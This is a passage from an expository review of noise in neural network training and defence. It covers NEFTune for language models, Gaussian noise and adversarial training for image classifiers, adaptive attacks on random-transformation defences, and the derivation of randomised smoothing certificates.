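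Jain, Chiang and colleagues think that noise mainly reduces overfitting, so that the model copies the style of its instruction set less closely and keeps more of what it learned in pretraining. As they would expect, the model trained on Alpaca with noise had a clearly higher loss on its training data than the one trained without noise, and a slightly lower loss on Evol-Instruct. Its answers to training questions also shared fewer words and phrases with the answers in the training data. This is weaker evidence, because overlap scores fall anyway when a long answer is compared with a short one.

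Less overfitting could itself produce longer answers on Alpaca, whose training answers average only 270 characters, but it explains the results on the other datasets less well. Evol-Instruct's training answers, for example, average 1,356 characters, and the noise moved the model's answers closer to that length.

The gains were also smaller with lighter training. With compressed weights, low-rank adapters and one pass through the data instead of three, NEFTune improved the Alpaca model by at most 4.7 points. This fits the overfitting explanation, since a single pass leaves less opportunity for memorisation, but the other differences could be responsible. Noise made practically no difference on four standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

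None of these results measures robustness. AlpacaEval uses ordinary instructions, and Jain, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously evaluate the effect on safety and reliability.

### Typos, rephrased prompts and attacks

There is little reason to expect NEFTune to protect a model against typos. Its noise keeps every embedding close to its original token, whereas a typo replaces whole tokens and often adds new ones. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that random character changes altered the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words at the same rate. Part of that difference comes from how they matched the rates, because changing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words. Even so, a flatter function around the original embedding gives little information about the model's output on such a different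 input.

Training on damaged text helps more directly, as it did in translation. Tao and colleagues report that it improved accuracy on noisy inputs by up to 19% without harming performance on clean ones. Larger models still need such training. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered the accuracy of even the largest models it tested by several points, and that commercial frontier models lost about as much as open ones.

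*Brittlebench* found rephrased prompts less harmful, and noise in the embeddings is a more plausible remedy for them. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) reports that the rephrasings that hurt a model most tend to lie far from the original question in embedding space. Its training method therefore searches for harmful perturbations of the model's internal representations instead of harmful rephrasings, so its results don't show whether random perturbations would work.

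Other successors also replace random noise with chosen noise. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) computes the direction in which changing each embedding entry would raise the loss, then moves the entry by 0.0001 in that direction. Chosen noise can do worse than random noise on ordinary answers. Jain, Chiang and colleagues compared NEFTune with FreeLB, an older method that uses chosen noise, on a Llama model trained on Evol-Instruct. With ChatGPT as the judge, the win rate was 62.3% without noise, 63.5% with FreeLB and 67.5% with NEFTune. The ranking could easily be reversed for resistance to adversarial inputs.

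Developers have adopted NEFTune anyway because it adds almost no work or compute. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) lists it with α = 5 in the instruction tuning of two models, "for increased robustness". *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) uses it when fine-tuning a model to find names, dates and amounts in 1,693 financial sentences. Neither example is evidence that the noise helped. The best-supported reason to use NEFTune is still the original one, which is to improve a model's conversational answers when it trains for several passes on a small instruction dataset.

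## Gaussian noise in the training of image classifiers

Pixel noise fits the classical theory better than any of the text schemes does. An image is already a list of numbers, and Gaussian noise averages to zero and has the same variance in every direction, as Bishop's analysis assumes. Each time an image is used in training, the program adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value and clips the results to the permitted range of 0 to 1. The label stays the same.

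### Choosing the noise strength

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) found in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* that the choice of σ matters a great deal. They took ResNet-50, a widely used image network already trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and trained it further with noise on half of the images in each batch, leaving the other half clean to preserve accuracy on ordinary photos. Of the noise strengths they tried, about 0.5 worked best. This is half the full brightness range, so Bishop's small-noise result can only be a rough guide.

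The main test was ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths, to ImageNet photos. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths, before and after noise training with σ = 0.5.

| Category | Ordinary network → noise-trained network |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 29 → 58, shot 27 → 59, impulse 24 → 57 |
| Blur | defocus 39 → 47, glass 27 → 38, motion 39 → 43, zoom 36 → 42 |
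| Weather | snow 33 → 35, frost 38 → 44, fog 46 → 44, brightness 68 → 68 |
| Digital | contrast 39 → 39, elastic distortion 45 → 50, pixelation 45 → 55, JPEG compression 53 → 62 |

Average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Without the three noise corruptions, which resemble the training noise, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.1% to 75.9%. These results agree with the theory's first two predictions, since ImageNet is large enough that noise no longer helps on clean images but still helps on noisy ones.

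The best training noise was stronger than any Gaussian noise in the benchmark, where σ ranges from 0.08 to 0.38. When Rusak and colleagues trained on the benchmark's strengths instead, accuracy on Gaussian noise rose further, to 67%, but accuracy on the twelve other corruptions was only 45.2%, lower than with the stronger noise.

The loss of clean accuracy can be larger. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained an Inception v3 classifier from scratch with noise on every image, drawing σ at random for each image between zero and a maximum. Clean accuracy was 75.9% without noise, 75.5% with a maximum σ of 0.1, 74.2% with 0.4 and 72.4% with 0.8. Rusak and colleagues probably lost less because they started from a trained network and kept half the images clean.

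Training with fresh noise doesn't prevent overfitting. Ford and colleagues trained a network with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.15) on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Under noise of the same strength, the network correctly classified 99.9% of its training images but only 77.5% of new images.

### Fog and low contrast

Noise training probably harms accuracy on fog and contrast more than the table suggests. The public ImageNet-C images are saved as JPEG files, which adds compression artefacts to every corruption. Ford and colleagues tested the same Inception networks on these files and on freshly corrupted images without compression. The table gives average accuracy for the network without noise training and the one trained with a maximum σ of 0.4.

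| Corruption | Uncompressed: ordinary | Uncompressed: noise-trained | JPEG files: ordinary | JPEG files: noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% | 52.4% | 52.3% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% | 35.9% | 35.8% |

Noise training lowered performance by six points on both fog and low contrast, but JPEG compression hid the loss, probably because noise training also makes a network better at handling JPEG artefacts. Rusak and colleagues used the JPEG files, so their networks may have had the same weakness.

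The damage was much greater on CIFAR-10. Noise training with a maximum σ of only 0.1 raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 76.3% to 81.2%, but lowered accuracy on fog from 90.4% to 71.5% and on low contrast from 92.2% to 58.9%. At the strongest contrast reduction, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 19.4%. A maximum σ of 0.4 lowered the overall average to 74.7%.

Fog and low contrast shrink the brightness differences between neighbouring parts of an image. A network trained on strong noise learns to ignore faint differences, because in its training images they are mostly noise. In a foggy image, faint differences may be all that remains of an object. This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it directly.

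Gaussian noise added independently to each pixel practically never reproduces the effect of fog, because fog shifts many pixels together. In principle it could turn any image into its foggy version, since before clipping it can produce every possible change.

Other forms of randomisation can help where Gaussian noise falls short. Rusak and colleagues combined noise with images redrawn in random artistic styles, which raised accuracy to 57% on fog and 53% on contrast. AugMix, which mixes several random alterations of the same image, reached 50.4% accuracy on corruptions other than noise, against 47.1% for training with noise alone.

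### From one kind of noise to another

Earlier experiments had suggested that training on one corruption hardly helps with others. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one kind of distortion, to sort images into 16 categories. The networks did better than human observers on the distortion they were trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than chance on uniform noise, although the two kinds of noise look similar to people.

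Training on more kinds of distortion did not make networks robust to a kind of noise they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight distortions each, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. On the noise left out of their training, the networks' accuracy was only 11% to 14%. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that kind of noise scored more than 70%.

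These results seem to contradict those of Rusak and colleagues, whose Gaussian training more than doubled accuracy on impulse noise, which is essentially salt-and-pepper noise. Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments used far stronger noise. Geirhos and colleagues also turned their images grey and reduced the contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise, which made the images harder to classify. Rusak and colleagues started from a network that already recognised ordinary photos. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, but no experiment has separated their effects.

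*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) again found little carry-over when it fine-tuned an image transformer on 10,000 ImageNet images with either Gaussian noise or blur. Each kind of training improved accuracy on images with the same corruption but barely changed it on images with the other. Rusak and colleagues, by contrast, saw gains of 4 to 11 points on every kind of blur after many passes through a much larger training set. Carry-over evidently happens, but it depends on the details of training.

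Some kinds of noise do more harm than others, even when each pixel is changed independently. Rusak and colleagues trained a small generator network to find the distribution of pixel noise that most confuses the classifier. An ordinary ResNet-50 failed on a typical image once Gaussian noise reached a length of 39, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With the learned noise, it failed at a length of 16. Training the classifier against such noise is a more complicated procedure and improved its ImageNet-C accuracy modestly, from 49.4% to 51.1%.

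### Corruption robustness in 2025 and 2026

*LAION-C* (2025) reports that recent large image models approach the highest possible scores on ImageNet-C, and argues that most of the benchmark's corruptions are now familiar to them. Blur and JPEG artefacts are common in images from the web, so a model may do well because it trained on them. *LAION-C* therefore introduced six new distortions, which remained difficult for the best models it tested, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini.

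Varied training data thus seems to have partly replaced deliberate noise. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model pretrained on a large dataset can make it much more robust than training from scratch. In *DINOv3* (2025), a large pretrained image model had the best ImageNet-C robustness of the models compared, even though only a linear classifier on top of it was trained for the task.

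Gaussian noise is still a problem for image classifiers. *SwordBench* (2026) found that it noticeably lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, from the third of the five ImageNet-C noise strengths upwards. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) reports that even light noise can cause errors, and that the design of a network affects how many. For example, layers that average neighbouring values reduce noise, whereas layers that take the maximum pick out values that noise has raised.

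Researchers still do not agree on why some models handle corruptions better than others. One popular idea is that networks rely too much on texture, which noise and blur destroy, and too little on shape. But *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) notes that large-scale tests have contradicted several explanations of this kind.

### Why random noise misses the worst direction

Resistance to changes chosen by an opponent differs from resistance to random noise, as a linear classifier illustrates. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 150,528 inputs. The classifier chooses a class by whether a weighted sum of these inputs is above or below a threshold. The images whose sum equals the threshold form a flat decision boundary, and only the part of a change at right angles to this boundary can affect the chosen class.

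Suppose an image lies at distance 1 from the boundary and every input receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.25. The total length of the noise is about 0.25 × √150,528, or 97, but nearly all of it moves the image parallel to the boundary. In any single direction, including the one towards the boundary, the standard deviation is still only 0.25. The noise causes an error only if it moves the image at least four standard deviations towards the boundary, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.

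An attacker who knows the weights can move the image straight towards the boundary and cross it with a change of length just over 1. If all the weights are about equally large, each input value changes by about 0.0026, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

Training on random noise provides little signal for correcting this. Over 90 passes with fresh noise, the classifier has about a 0.3% chance of misclassifying this image even once. Moving the boundary further away still lowers the log loss, but only slightly when the model is already confident on nearly every noisy version.

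Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the same relationship holds approximately for curved boundaries that are nearly flat around the image. A change in a random direction typically has to be about √d times as long as the shortest harmful change to cross the boundary, where d is the number of inputs. For the image above, √d is about 388.

They also considered an opponent who can search only within m random directions. To cause an error, this opponent needs a change about √(d/m) times as long as the minimum over all directions. With 1% of the directions, the factor is 10. In the linear example, an opponent with about 1,500 random directions could therefore cause an error with a change of length 10, while ordinary noise of length 97 almost never does.

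Fawzi and colleagues checked this formula on four networks with 1,000 images each. In every case, the average length of the harmful changes was within 10% of the prediction. The searches covered between 1% and 100% of directions, so they don't directly test purely random noise, which is also the case where the proof requires the flattest boundary.

The tests by Rusak and colleagues allow a rough check of the theory. The ordinary ResNet-50 failed when Gaussian noise reached a median length of 39. When an attacker could make changes of length 0.12, the network misclassified 59% of the images, including those it got wrong without any change. Random noise therefore had to be more than 300 times as long, which is close to the 388 that the theory suggests.

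### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Ford and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same geometry. For a linear classifier, the error rate in noise determines the distance to the nearest error exactly:

distance = σ · z

Here z is the number of standard deviations that Gaussian noise exceeds with a probability equal to the error rate. In the example, an error rate of 3 in 100,000 corresponds to z = 4, and 0.25 × 4 = 1. If a CIFAR-10 classifier misclassifies 1% of the noisy versions of an image at σ = 0.1, z is about 2.33 and the nearest error is at distance 0.23, while the noise has a length of about 5.5.

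If this relationship held for real networks, fewer errors in noise would mean an attacker had to make larger changes to cause an error. Ford and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks by comparing the noise strength that causes 1% errors with the distance to the nearest error a search could find. Most results were close to the linear prediction. Noise training and adversarial training, which uses deliberately harmful changes, both increased the two quantities on average, but noise training mainly increased the tolerance to noise, while adversarial training mainly increased the distance to the nearest error.

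For any classifier, a theorem uses the error rate on noisy versions of an image to limit how far those versions can typically be from an error. At least half of them lie within σ · z of a misclassified image, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability equal to the error rate. With 1% errors and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images are therefore within 0.23 of a misclassified image. A classifier therefore cannot be robust around noisy images unless it makes very few errors on them.

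The theorem doesn't guarantee the reverse, because an error region can be very close to an image and still so thin that random noise almost never lands in it. The theorem also concerns noisy images, so for clean images the link depends on the experiments. The link can be loose, as one of Ford and colleagues' examples shows. Noise with σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet network mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time, which predicts an error at distance 0.246. A search for the poodle error found one at 0.189, but a search for any error found another class at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

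Even where the linear formula holds, better accuracy in noise gives little protection. In the earlier example, reducing the error rate tenfold, from about 3 in 100,000 to 3 in a million, moves the nearest error only from distance 1 to 1.13. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about 6 in 10¹⁶, which is too low to confirm by random testing.

The measured gains are correspondingly modest. Rusak and colleagues attacked their networks under two kinds of limit, one on the total length of the change to the image and one on the change to any single colour value. The table also includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

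| Training | Clean images | Attack: length up to 0.12 | Attack: up to 0.001 per value | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 41.1% | 18.1% | 39.2% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.3% | 49.0% | 28.1% | 49.4% |
| Learned noise | 75.7% | 50.1% | 28.6% | 51.1% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% | 29.1% |

Training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 8 points under one attack and 10 under the other, without lowering accuracy on clean images. Ford and colleagues are therefore right that training with noise gives some robustness. But a change of 0.001 is a quarter of one brightness level, and the usual limit in ImageNet tests is four levels, about 16 times as large. At that limit, a network that scores 28.1% under the smaller attack would probably misclassify almost every image.

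*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) found that stronger Gaussian noise in training gave more protection against attacks. If developers also add noise when a noise-trained network makes predictions, they can calculate a certified radius around an image, within which provably no perturbation changes the prediction.

Measuring accuracy in Gaussian noise takes little compute and is most useful as a warning that a defence may not work. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that later attacks had defeated, and none of the defences had improved accuracy in noise. The warning can be wrong, however. A digit classifier with real protection against small changes had 78.2% accuracy in noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary one. It had apparently learned to round its inputs towards black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

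### Training on the worst perturbation

Adversarial training minimises the largest loss that any perturbation within a fixed limit can cause, rather than the average loss over random perturbations. The program can't find that largest loss exactly, so it usually approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, PGD uses the gradient of the loss to move every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any change that exceeds the limit back within it. After several steps, the program trains the network on the altered image.

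Adversarial training takes much more computation than adding noise. With ten search steps, each update needs about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. Faster versions take fewer steps or reuse computations, but they tend to give weaker results. *EasyRobust* (2025), a software toolkit for training robust image models, compared its own adversarially trained ResNet-50 with two faster versions on ImageNet. Its network was 6.3 and 8.7 points more accurate under attack, and 5.1 and 9.5 points more accurate on clean images.

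The adversarial network in the last table was trained with one of these faster methods, so its clean accuracy of 60.5% is lower than it needs to be. Even if it were 5 points higher, it would still be about 10 points below the ordinary network's. Adversarial training still commonly lowers clean accuracy, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) notes.

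The standard test is now AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists the robust models that the public ranking RobustBench has evaluated with it: 98 for CIFAR-10, at a perturbation limit of eight brightness levels, and 30 for ImageNet, at a limit of four. Robustness to these attacks remains difficult to achieve. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network trained with ten PGD steps scored 47.0% under AutoAttack at the smallest of four limits and 11.5% at the largest.

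The same comparison shows that saving computation can reduce robustness. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a faster method scored 22.7% at the smallest limit, almost as much as the 23.8% from ten-step training. At the largest limit, the faster method scored 0%, against 4.1% for ten-step training.

More computation alone is unlikely to solve the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used 238 training runs to estimate how robustness grows with model size, data and computation. It concluded that the methods of the time would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to match human robustness.

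Robustness to adversarial perturbations also does not guarantee robustness to ordinary image corruptions. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored ten points lower on ImageNet-C than the normally trained one. Its accuracy was lower on fog (5.8% against 45.8%) and low contrast (7.8% against 39.1%), but higher on pixelation (53.4% against 44.8%). On CIFAR-10, Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised overall accuracy on corrupted images from 76.3% to 80.9%, but again lowered it on fog and contrast. Adversarial training could therefore be worse than no robustness training for a camera that has to work in bad weather.

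## Randomising inputs at prediction time: random transformations and randomised smoothing

A classifier can also randomise its inputs at prediction time, so that an attacker has to find a change that causes an error whichever random version is drawn. Random transformation defences alter each image before classifying it. Their developers tested them by running attacks, but stronger attacks later overturned most of the results. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and takes the most common prediction. It comes with a proof, which still holds, that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the outcome.

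### Random resizing and padding

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) put two random steps in front of ordinary ImageNet classifiers. The first resizes a 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330. The second places it at a random position in a black 331-by-331 frame. Together they can produce 12,528 versions of an image. The classifiers need no retraining and lose little accuracy. Of 5,000 images that Inception v3 had classified correctly without these steps, it still classified 97.3% correctly with them.

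Xie and colleagues reasoned that an attack with many small steps tailors its change to one exact input, so moving or resizing the image slightly should make the attack fail. In their first test, where the attacker didn't know about the random steps, a strong attack of this kind cut Inception v3's accuracy to 0% without the defence, but only to 96.9% with it. In a harder test, the attacker knew about the defence and looked for a change that worked on 21 fixed versions of the image at once. The most successful of these attacks reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 32.8%. Xie and colleagues did not try an attack on all 12,528 versions, which they called "computationally impossible".

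In a public competition in 2017, the defence combined with an adversarially trained network scored 0.924 and came second out of 107 entries. The adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th.

### How averaging restores the gradient

An attacker can sample the random versions instead of considering all 12,528. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) drew a fresh sample at every step of the attack, calculated the gradient for each version, and moved the image in the average direction. This method, called expectation over transformation, reduced the defended network's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% with changes of at most eight brightness levels. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten random draws.

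The gradient from a single random draw is unreliable because only part of it is shared by nearly all versions of the image, in which the network recognises the same object. The rest depends on the object's exact position and size. Suppose that for some pixel the shared part is 1 and the rest is random, with a standard deviation of 3. An attacker who uses one draw moves the pixel in the right direction only 63% of the time. Averaging 30 draws reduces the standard deviation to about 0.55 and raises this to 97%.

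The earlier attack on 21 versions failed for a different reason. It used the same versions throughout, so the change fitted those 21 and worked poorly on others, much as a model overfits when it trains on fixed noisy copies. Fresh draws reduce this overfitting in both attacks and training.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference whose developers claimed, without proof, that the defences withstood an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven made the gradient useless to standard attacks by using randomness, steps such as rounding that have no useful gradient, or very long chains of computation. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the claims about them held up.

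In the harder test by Xie and colleagues, a single-step attack left 32.8% accuracy and one of the strongest many-step attacks left 62.9%. This was a warning sign, because an attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. The comparison is rough, since the two attacks had different limits on the size of the change. Athalye and colleagues list four more signs, such as random guessing finding errors where a gradient-based attack finds none. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five checks even when its apparent robustness comes from a hidden gradient.

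The accepted standard is therefore an adaptive attack. The attacker designs it after the defence is complete and may use any knowledge of the defence except the random numbers it will draw. If the developers change the defence, they need a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues add that a defence isn't more robust merely because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

### The Barrage of Random Transforms

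Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) responded with more randomness. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, they combined many transformations that were each too weak to protect a network alone. Their defence, BaRT, picks a random set of transformations, applies them in random order, and randomises the strength of each. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and colour changes among the transformations.

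NVIDIA's summary of the original results reports that, with up to 25 transformations, the correct class was among the network's five highest-ranked classes 57.1% of the time under attack, a 24-fold improvement on earlier defences. It also reports that, with ten transformations, attempts to force a particular wrong class never succeeded. Raff and colleagues averaged over random draws in their attacks, so they avoided the mistake of the earlier tests.

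*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) identifies another flaw in the original attack on BaRT. Some of BaRT's transformations have no useful gradient, so the attack trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradient instead. These networks could only move information about ten pixels, far too little to imitate a crop of a large image.

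Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT, since the original code was not public, and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16 brightness levels. The network's accuracy was 88.1% without an attack and 52.3% under the attack with imitated gradients. An attack that ignored the transformations when calculating the gradient reduced accuracy to 36.5%. An attack that used exact gradients where they exist, and imitations only for the rest, reduced it to 25.2%.

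They then tried to build the best defence of this kind. They started from 33 transformations, all with usable gradients, and tuned how often and how strongly the defence applied each one. They also improved the attack with a different loss function and a better way of combining noisy gradients from successive steps.

| Attack | Imagenette, limit 16 levels | CIFAR-10, limit 8 levels |
|---|---|---|
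| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with averaging | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Ordinary averaging attack | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Improved attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, the standard method for testing random defences would have made this one look successful. AutoAttack, the usual test for image classifiers without randomness, hardly harmed it. On CIFAR-10, the network still classified about 30% of the images correctly under attack, but a stronger attack might lower that figure too. Sitawarin and colleagues also used their attack to adversarially train the defended network. This helped considerably on CIFAR-10, but the network still did worse than one trained with ordinary adversarial training and no random transformations.

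### Many defences were hardly random at all

Sitawarin and colleagues needed a complicated attack, but much simpler attacks were enough for most earlier defences. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated published attacks on five random defences, but used a single random draw per step instead of averaging over several, and adjusted the number and size of the steps.

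The attacks still succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. The original attack on random resizing and padding used 1,000 steps with 30 draws each, or 30,000 gradients. Gao and colleagues needed 200 steps with one draw each and again succeeded on every image.

This works because an attack with many small steps already averages over draws, so the errors largely cancel. In the example above, one draw gives the right direction 63% of the time, so 200 steps move the pixel a net 52 steps in the right direction on average, with a standard deviation of about 14.

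Averaging gradients over several random draws at each step helps the attacker when the defence is random enough. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5 on ImageNet, attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class succeeded 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each and 40.3% with 100 steps of ten draws each, which takes the same number of gradients.

### The trade-off with invariance

Strong random transformations also make images harder to classify, so developers usually fine-tune the network on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this undoes the protection, because the transformations make no difference to an attack if the network is invariant to them, meaning that it gives the same answer for every random version of an image.

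They illustrate this with a one-number input x, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean +1 for one class or −1 for the other. The best classifier uses only the sign of x. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 to every input, and the attacker may shift x by up to ε. The table gives the results of their formulas for ε = 0.5 when the added number has variance 1.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive |
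|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Defence, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Defence, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Defence, retrained, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The defence helps at first by the measure in the last column, which Gao and colleagues use. Retraining then removes part of the gain by moving the decision boundary to allow for the mean shift, and voting removes the rest by averaging out the randomness.

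The middle column is less favourable to the defence, which lowers accuracy under attack from 69.1% to 60.9%. A larger share of correct answers survives the attack, but only because the classifier now gets many borderline inputs wrong even without an attack. Gao and colleagues likewise conclude that the apparent robustness comes from errors the defence introduces.

Real networks behaved similarly. When Gao and colleagues applied up to six BaRT transformations to Imagenette images, fine-tuning raised accuracy above 90% but also raised the success rate of attacks to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 or more, attacks targeting a particular class almost never succeeded before fine-tuning, but succeeded far more often after it.

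Random transformations can still slow down an attacker who can only submit images and read the results, especially one with few attempts. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, point out that the randomness then acts as noise in the attacker's search. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) treats random transformations as one of two options for defending against such attackers. It notes that they may also reduce accuracy for honest users, whereas changes to the reported scores can leave the prediction unchanged.

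*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded from a series of broken defences that randomness rarely helps unless there is a principled reason to include it; randomised smoothing has such a reason.

### A vote under Gaussian noise

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from any existing one, called the base classifier. To classify an image, the new classifier adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, runs the base classifier on the result, and repeats this many times. It then returns the class that the base classifier chose most often.

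Lecuyer and co-authors proposed this as a provable defence and used it to build the first certified classifier on ImageNet. Their proof relied on results about data privacy and guaranteed less robustness than the method achieves. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise.

In the two-class case, the base classifier returns class A for a share pA of the noisy copies of image x, where pA is more than one half. An attacker adds a change δ of length |δ| to x. The noisy copies now cluster around x + δ, and the vote stays the same if A still gets more than half. The proof has to show that A keeps this majority, using no information about the base classifier except pA.

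It does so by finding the worst possible base classifier. The inputs that it assigns to B have a total probability of 1 − pA under the original noise. To make the attack as harmful as possible, these should be the inputs that become most likely after the move relative to before. For an input x′, that ratio is

exp(δ·(x′ − x)/σ² − |δ|²/(2σ²))

It depends only on how far x′ lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst base classifier therefore outputs B for every point beyond a certain distance in that direction, so its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ.

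The rest takes place along one line. In any single direction, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. For A to have probability pA, the worst boundary must be at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) from x. Moving the image by |δ| towards it leaves A with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ)

This is more than one half as long as the expression in the outer brackets is positive, so no change shorter than the following length can alter the vote:

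certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

If σ is 0.5 and the base classifier outputs A for 99% of the noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. A change of length 1.0 leaves A with at least 63% of the votes, but a change of length 1.2 could leave it with only 47%.

Ford and colleagues used the same formula for the distance to the nearest error, but there it was exact only for linear classifiers. Smoothing takes a vote over predictions on noisy copies of the image, which turns the formula into a guarantee for any base classifier. A single prediction can be wrong if the input falls in a thin region of errors close to the image, but too few of the noisy copies fall there to decide the vote.

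With more than two classes, the guarantee also uses pB, an upper limit on the share of votes for any other single class:

radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

If pA is 0.8 and no other class has a probability above 0.05, the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.62. The simpler two-class form, which Cohen and colleagues use in practice, treats all the other votes as if they went to a single class and gives a radius of 0.42.

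They also proved that it is impossible to certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because for any input change longer than the radius, some base classifier has the same probabilities but a different class wins the vote. A real network may still resist longer changes, since it is unlikely to be the worst case.

Randomised smoothing is consistent with the trade-off described by Gao and colleagues. Random transformations stop protecting a network as it becomes invariant to them, but the smoothing certificate depends on invariance, because a network whose predictions are consistent under noise has a pA close to 1 and a large certified radius. In the one-number example, voting reproduces the original classifier, as Cohen and colleagues prove it does for every linear two-class classifier. The vote then adds no robustness, but the certified radius equals the true distance to the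 boundary.

### Estimating the vote

The value of pA for a neural network is unknown, so it has to be estimated from samples. Cohen and colleagues first use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then classify 100,000 new copies to calculate a lower limit on pA with 99.9% confidence. If 99% of the new copies are assigned to the guessed class, the lower limit is about 0.989. At σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of just under 1.15, compared with 1.16 if pA were known to be 0.99.

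The number of samples also limits the certified radius. If all n copies agree, the lower limit on pA at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, even for a base classifier that always gives the same answer. Using ten times as many samples raises this maximum only to about 4.35σ.

Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a single graphics processor, and certifying a smaller CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds. Prediction without a certificate, using 100 noisy copies of each image, took only 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and reached 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25.

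When the vote is close, the method can abstain to avoid returning the wrong winner. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker could exploit this with a change slightly shorter than the certified radius, which may bring the vote so close to a tie that the classifier usually abstains.

### Training on the same noise

The proof holds for any base classifier, but one that has never trained on noise will usually misclassify the noisy copies. With strong noise, hardly any noisy image resembles an ordinary one. The vote may then choose the wrong class, and a certificate shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on images with fresh Gaussian noise of the same σ.

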